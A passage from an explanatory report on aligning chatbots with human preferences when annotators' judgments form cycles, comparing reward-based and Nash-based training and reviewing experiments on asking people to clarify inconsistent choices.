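Liu and colleagues compare the results of the two kinds of training when the penalty for departing from the original behavior is close to zero and no two answers are tied.

| Majority preferences | Reward-based training | Nash-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fits | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| Bradley–Terry does not fit, but there is a Condorcet winner | The answer with the highest fitted reward, which may not be the winner | The Condorcet winner |
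| No Condorcet winner | The answer with the highest fitted reward | A mix of at least three answers |

Nash-based and reward-based training can give different results even when one option beats every other by majority. For example, suppose two annotators rank three options X, Y, Z and three annotators rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others 3–2, so Nash-based training always gives Z. But X beats Y 5–0, which gives X the highest Borda count, so reward-based training always gives X.

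Liu and colleagues consider Z the better result, but this is debatable because Z is the last choice of two of the five people, while X is nobody's last choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as generally favoring broadly acceptable answers, which can be good compromises or bland ones.

### The case for mixing

A model that predicts comparisons directly can keep the direction and size of every majority, whereas fitting rewards to the three-answer votes discards 92% of the squared log odds. The Nash mix is also less sensitive to duplicates. Halpern and colleagues warn that chatbots produce many rewordings of the same answer, and that these near-copies can change the learned rewards. If we add an exact copy of C to the three answers, A's Borda count falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and B's rises from 0.50 to 0.57, so B ranks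 first. The Nash mix still gives A 40% of the time and B 20%, and the two copies of C share the other 40%.

Munos and colleagues add that the mix changes smoothly as the population changes, while reward-based training can switch abruptly from one answer to another. However, the mix changes smoothly only while the cycle lasts. If C beat A with 51% of the votes, the mix would be 49% A, 2% B and 49% C. If C got 49%, A would beat both other answers and the chatbot would always give A. The usual penalty softens this jump, but the choice can still depend heavily on a very narrow majority.

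### Errors, randomness and weak evidence of cycles

The most serious objection to Nash learning is that a model designed to reproduce the votes also reproduces their errors. If all thirty annotators share the ranking A, B, C and 12 of their votes are errors, the Nash mix outputs C, everyone's least favorite answer, 40% of the time. Reward-based training would at least favor A. Using Nash learning therefore requires the same evidence about the cause of a cycle as the other remedies do.

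Even if the cycle is real, the mix may not suit the users. With the three groups described earlier, it gives 34% of people their first choice, while always giving A does so for 40%. With the illustrative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the mix earns an average of 1.0, versus 1.1 for always giving A. The mix is worse here because it guards against a rival chatbot that no user ever sees. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that planning for the worst opponent is more pessimistic than maximizing a reward, and may not be the right aim.

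A defender can reply that 60% of people would prefer a chatbot that always gave C to one that always gave A, and no alternative has such a majority over the mix. Halpern and colleagues also report that Nash learning has optimal welfare guarantees. Such a guarantee limits how badly a method can do, but it doesn't ensure the best average in a particular case.

Randomizing also means that someone who asks the $5,000 question twice may get a recommendation the first time and a question the second. That may be harmless for recipes, but it is harder to defend when the answers give conflicting medical advice.

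Results from trained chatbots do not establish whether preference cycles matter. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a Nash-based method that brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo had also labeled the training comparisons and supplied example answers, so the result shows only that the method can work.

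Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same chatbot on preferences from either Bradley–Terry or the General Preference Model. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chatbot's answers to its own after three rounds.

| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 48.3% | 37.7% |
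| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 41.5% | 39.0% |

Chatbots trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but their answers were 20% longer with the smaller model and 65% longer with the larger one. After adjustment for length, Bradley–Terry did better in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may be better at recognizing the value of comprehensive answers, but the figures fit equally well with a simple bias toward long ones.

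Huang and colleagues got their best results by giving the cyclic part less weight. In round t of training, they multiplied the reward part of the hybrid's score by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and 42% of its normal weight in the third. The chatbot's length-adjusted win rate was 41.9% with this schedule, 40.6% with normal weights throughout, and 38.7% with λ = −1, which emphasizes cycles. The differences are small, but they fit the evidence from Chatbot Arena, where the cyclic component of human votes was small and modeling it barely improved predictions.

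## Asking people to clarify

All the remedies so far use judgments people have already given. A learner can instead show people the conflicting judgments and ask what they meant. Their replies can show whether someone made a mistake or the situations really differed.

### Showing someone their own cycle

Suppose one annotator compares all three investment answers and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These three judgments form a smallest conflicting set, so the annotator only needs to see those three. The algorithms described earlier find such sets when there are many judgments. The annotator can reply in four ways.

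| Reply | What the learner records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "C over A was a slip." | A over C | The ranking A, B, C |
| "I had different users in mind." | The kind of user behind each judgment | No conflict, but some comparisons are missing |
| "Some of them are equally good." | Ties | Consistent only if enough pairs tie |
| "I stand by all three." | The cycle | No single reward function fits |

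A clarifying question should not suggest which judgment was the mistake. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the annotator has a consistent ranking, errs on 10% of comparisons, and was equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, then the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a probability of 30%. The other three have about 3% each. Asking only "Did you mean A over C?" would favor the first ranking, even though the second and third are just as likely.

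If the annotator had different users in mind, the learner will need to ask another question. Suppose C over A was about beginners and the other two judgments were about people in a hurry. The learner can infer that beginners should get C rather than A, but not how B compares with either one for them.

Letting annotators call two options equal helps less than it seems to. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Changing the last answer to an exact tie still leaves a contradiction, because A can't equal C if A beats B and B beats C. Two exact ties also leave a contradiction, so all three comparisons would have to be ties. But if "equal" means only "too close to tell", two ties are enough. For example, if the annotator can't notice differences in reward smaller than 1, and the rewards are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C, then C is noticeably better than A, but B isn't noticeably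 different from either.

Annotators need to be able to give the last reply because they may have made no mistake. *On choice inconsistency* argues that an outsider can't tell which of several inconsistent choices is wrong, and that the person may consider none of them wrong if context affects how much they value each option. In that case the developer should change the model, as Mousseau and colleagues advise, for example by adding context or predicting comparisons directly.

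The learner should also recheck for conflicts after every correction. If the annotator switches from preferring A over B to preferring B over A, but also prefers A over a fourth answer D and D over B, the correction creates a new cycle.

### What people do when they see a conflict

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports only a handful of experiments on whether people break rules of rational choice by mistake or on purpose. In one, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 people, mostly students, went through three stages.

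First, participants decided whether they wanted each of several rules to make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. To check that people were not accepting just any rule, the researchers also offered the reverse of each one. Reversed transitivity would give the same person C rather than A, forcing a preference cycle. The transitivity rule was wanted by 83% of participants, and 11% wanted its reverse.

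In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many of which the researchers had picked because they tend to produce violations. In the third stage, participants saw each violation next to the rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The screen had no default option, and the only message on it was that the rule implied a different choice. Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay.

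| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

(Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is better. "Other" covers people who both dropped the rule and changed their choices, and people whose new choices still broke it.)

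People who broke transitivity usually treated their choices as the mistake. Nobody kept reversed transitivity and changed their choices to form the cycle it required. This is encouraging for clarification, which needs to resolve such cycles. But the sample of transitivity violations is small, and some of the gambles made mistakes easy to see. In two of the transitivity tests, one option was clearly better than the others (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine 2026, *Reconsidering mistakes*), whereas chatbot answers are rarely so easy to compare.

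Bayle and colleagues also reanalyzed the data, giving each person equal weight however many violations they had committed. People were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit a rule than to fit its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B.

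A follow-up experiment tested this second rule on 451 people online. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. In the laboratory, the figures had been 71% and 17%. The online experiment used slightly different gambles, and online participants may also pay less attention. Developers who collect feedback from crowdworkers should probably expect results closer to the online ones, with most conflicts left unresolved.

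An older experiment suggested that people often stand by their violations. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices that tested a principle closely related to independence. Under this principle, an outcome that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Each person read an argument against their choices and then chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

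As Bayle and colleagues note, larger experiments have since replicated this result. In one, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Of the 60 who broke the principle at first, 32 followed it after reading an argument in its favor. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading an argument against it. The share of people who broke the principle therefore stayed at about 41%. A developer who had shown people only the argument for the principle would have concluded that most violations were mistakes.

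### Choosing which question to ask

People can answer only so many questions, so a learner should choose those that will teach it most. The usual measure is expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the rewards now − expected uncertainty about them after the answer

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The same quantity can be written another way:

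information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the rewards were known

This second form shows why a question whose answer is uncertain can still be useless. Suppose two answers are so similar that every plausible reward function predicts a 50–50 vote. Knowing the rewards would not help the learner predict the vote, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For another pair, half of the plausible reward functions give the first answer a 95% chance of being chosen, and the other half give it a 5% chance. The learner again expects a 50–50 vote, but knowing the rewards would leave only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. A learner that chose questions only by how close the predicted vote was could not distinguish the two pairs, and might ask many questions that people find hard to judge.

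By the same measure, showing an annotator the whole conflict can be more informative than repeating one comparison. For the annotator with a 10% error rate, repeating the comparison of A and C would yield about 0.5 bits. Showing all three judgments would yield up to 2.05 bits, if the annotator could then state their true ranking without error.

However, information gain counts only what a question reveals about the hypotheses the learner is considering. If these are all reward functions, the learner can't distinguish someone who stands by a cycle of preferences from someone who keeps making errors, however often it asks. The learner also needs to consider the possibility that no single reward function fits.

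### Diagnosing what the earlier feedback missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied information gain to robots that first learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then infer that the distance to people does not matter, and a standard learner has to use its first questions to correct this error.

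Their method sorts the task's features into three groups. Features that vary too much across the demonstrations are underspecified, meaning the teacher probably did not attend to them. A language model flags features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The remaining features are well taught by the demonstrations. The learner keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, sets those for the irrelevant features near zero, and discards those for the underspecified features. Its uncertainty is then concentrated on the underspecified features, so the questions with the highest information gain compare movements that differ in those features.

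In simulations with two robot tasks and various missing features, this method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

The robot can also tell people what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In one study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two missing features. The corrected starting point and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But the researchers supplied the correct list of missing features, so the study did not test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. In the simulations, when a well-taught feature was classified as underspecified, the robot lost good information and performed worse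 until it had asked enough questions to recover.

Explanations also have a drawback. In simulations with one missing feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell, because answers that consider only one feature do not show how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed this problem too. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

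The same problem could arise with the investment answers. Someone who likes short answers and clear advice might choose C (20 words) over A (50 words) when told to focus on length, but choose A when told to focus on whether the answer makes a recommendation. Each vote would still be useful evidence about the feature the person was told to focus on, but the learner should not record it as an overall preference.

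Merker and colleagues address missing information rather than contradictions, and they assume that a true reward function exists. Their diagnosis could help when a cycle arises because people overlooked a feature, but not when people still endorse the cycle after considering everything.

### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

A developer can also try to prevent some conflicts by changing how people judge, instead of asking about the conflicts afterward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with comparisons of short clips from a delivery game, trying to make people's choices follow either each clip's summed reward or its regret. Some participants saw the relevant totals beside the clips, others learned to calculate them, and the rest saw a reworded question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects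 better decision-making?" for regret.

The table compares each group with a control group. "Better rewards" means that the learned reward function more often led to near-perfect driving.

| Method | Target | People in the group | Choices closer to the target? | Better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals shown | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Totals shown | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No |
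| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significantly | Yes |

Developers can show people the totals only when they already know the reward function, so doing this mainly demonstrates how easily people can be influenced. Training is more practical, but the regret training did not carry over to a new game. Participants who received it reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned to add up rewards. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret model to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

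Rewording a question takes little effort, but its effects are unpredictable. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each clip was likely to lead. The wording instead moved people's choices significantly toward the regret model, which the researchers were not targeting.

The third row of the table shows that choices can fit a model better and still produce worse rewards. Comparisons of summed reward can fail to identify the goal, as with the delivery van, so making people follow the summed-reward model more closely can remove useful information from their judgments.

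Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is plausible in their experiments, because they taught every participant the game's rules and rewards beforehand. Annotators comparing answers about investing have no list of rewards, and training might change their preferences as well as how they express them. A developer can test for this by giving random groups of annotators different wordings of a question and later asking all of them the same neutral question. If the groups still answer differently, the earlier wording affected more than how they express their preferences.

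The developer should record the question's wording with each vote, even when the wording changes only how people express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that one preference model can represent that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while the other can represent that buying a ticket was a bad decision. Someone who prefers a winning ticket when asked about outcomes but prefers not buying one when asked about decisions has not contradicted themselves, because the two questions are different.

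### Preferences about preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed resolving conflicts between preferences partly by considering which preferences people want to have. A preference gains weight if the person is glad to have it and loses weight if they wish they didn't. For example, an annotator may realize that they chose C over A because of C's friendly tone, and decide that they don't want tone to affect how they judge financial advice. Their preference for C over A then loses weight, and the other two judgments give the ranking A, B, C.

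Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* similarly distinguishes two kinds of inconsistent choices. Some come from preferences that people do not identify with, and people regard these choices as mistakes. Others come from preferences that people endorse even though the resulting behavior is inconsistent. On this view, a learner should correct only the mistakes.

The advantage of this approach is that the person, not the developer, decides what counts as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. But their results show that the rules people accept can be only weakly related to the choices they make. People broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that was not significant. In 37% of the conflicts, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

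Preferences about preferences can also contradict each other. In the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues, 78% of participants accepted a rule and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% accepted both. Some of them may have accepted a rule just to avoid making another choice, since the rule would then determine it. Asking them which rule they prefer to keep would help only if they had thought about either rule.

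The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified also applies to people's statements about their own preferences. An annotator who is happier with a friendly chatbot may still say that tone shouldn't matter, because that answer sounds sensible. A learner needs an assumption about how reliable such statements are before it can use them to overrule people's choices.

### The cost of asking and the risk of asking too late

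Clarification can require many questions. Someone who compares every pair of ten answers makes 45 judgments. If they have a consistent ranking but err 10% of the time, they will make 4.5 mistakes on average, and these will produce about 11 circular triads. Asking about every triad would take more than twice as many questions as there are mistakes. It is better to start by asking about a judgment that belongs to several triads, then check which conflicts remain.

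People may also put less effort into later questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1 and people therefore faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A learner that treated every unresolved conflict as a considered refusal to change would sometimes mistake exhaustion for such a refusal.

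Comparisons are less physically tiring than some alternatives. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with a separate group who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, respectively, but this difference was not significant with 12 people in each group.

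The timing of the judgments also matters. If a developer collects them all before training, the natural policy is to ask about each conflict rather than work around it. But people often judge new answers during training. Suppose annotators first see only A and B, and their 7–3 vote trains the chatbot to prefer A. Later the chatbot produces answer C, and the new votes create a cycle. The annotators reconsider and decide that preferring A to B was the mistake.

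Correcting the dataset does not undo the training. If A and B were equally likely at first, and the developer used the same training penalty as in earlier examples, the chatbot now gives B only about once in 4,800 answers. B would therefore rarely come up in further training, even though its reward has changed. The developer could keep all the judgments and saved copies of the chatbot, then retrain from a copy made before the mistake, but this is expensive with a large model. A noise model or some slack would let training continue without a pause, but would leave the mistaken judgment in the data.

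### When the conflict is between people

None of these questions can resolve a conflict between people who each have consistent preferences. If the thirty votes came from the three groups described earlier, every annotator could honestly say they had made no mistake. They could remove the group's cycle only if some of them voted against their own rankings.

Some annotators would probably revise their judgments if asked. In the online part of Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, which tested 500 people on the independence axiom, participants who broke the rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases. The figure for the reversed rule was also 31%, so many revisions may reflect confusion or a willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen. Suppose a developer showed annotators the Kemeny ranking A, B, C and invited anyone who had voted against it to reconsider. If two of the six people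 who preferred C to A gave in, A would win that pair 6–4 and the cycle would disappear, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Asking can still help with disagreements between people if the developer doesn't press for a particular answer. Annotators can explain how they understood the task, which may reveal that they were judging by different instructions. They can also say what kind of user they had in mind, which the learner can record as context. If real differences remain, the developer can ask whether everyone should get the same answer or whether the chatbot should adapt to each user. People may disagree about that too, and with three or more policies, their votes can form another cycle.
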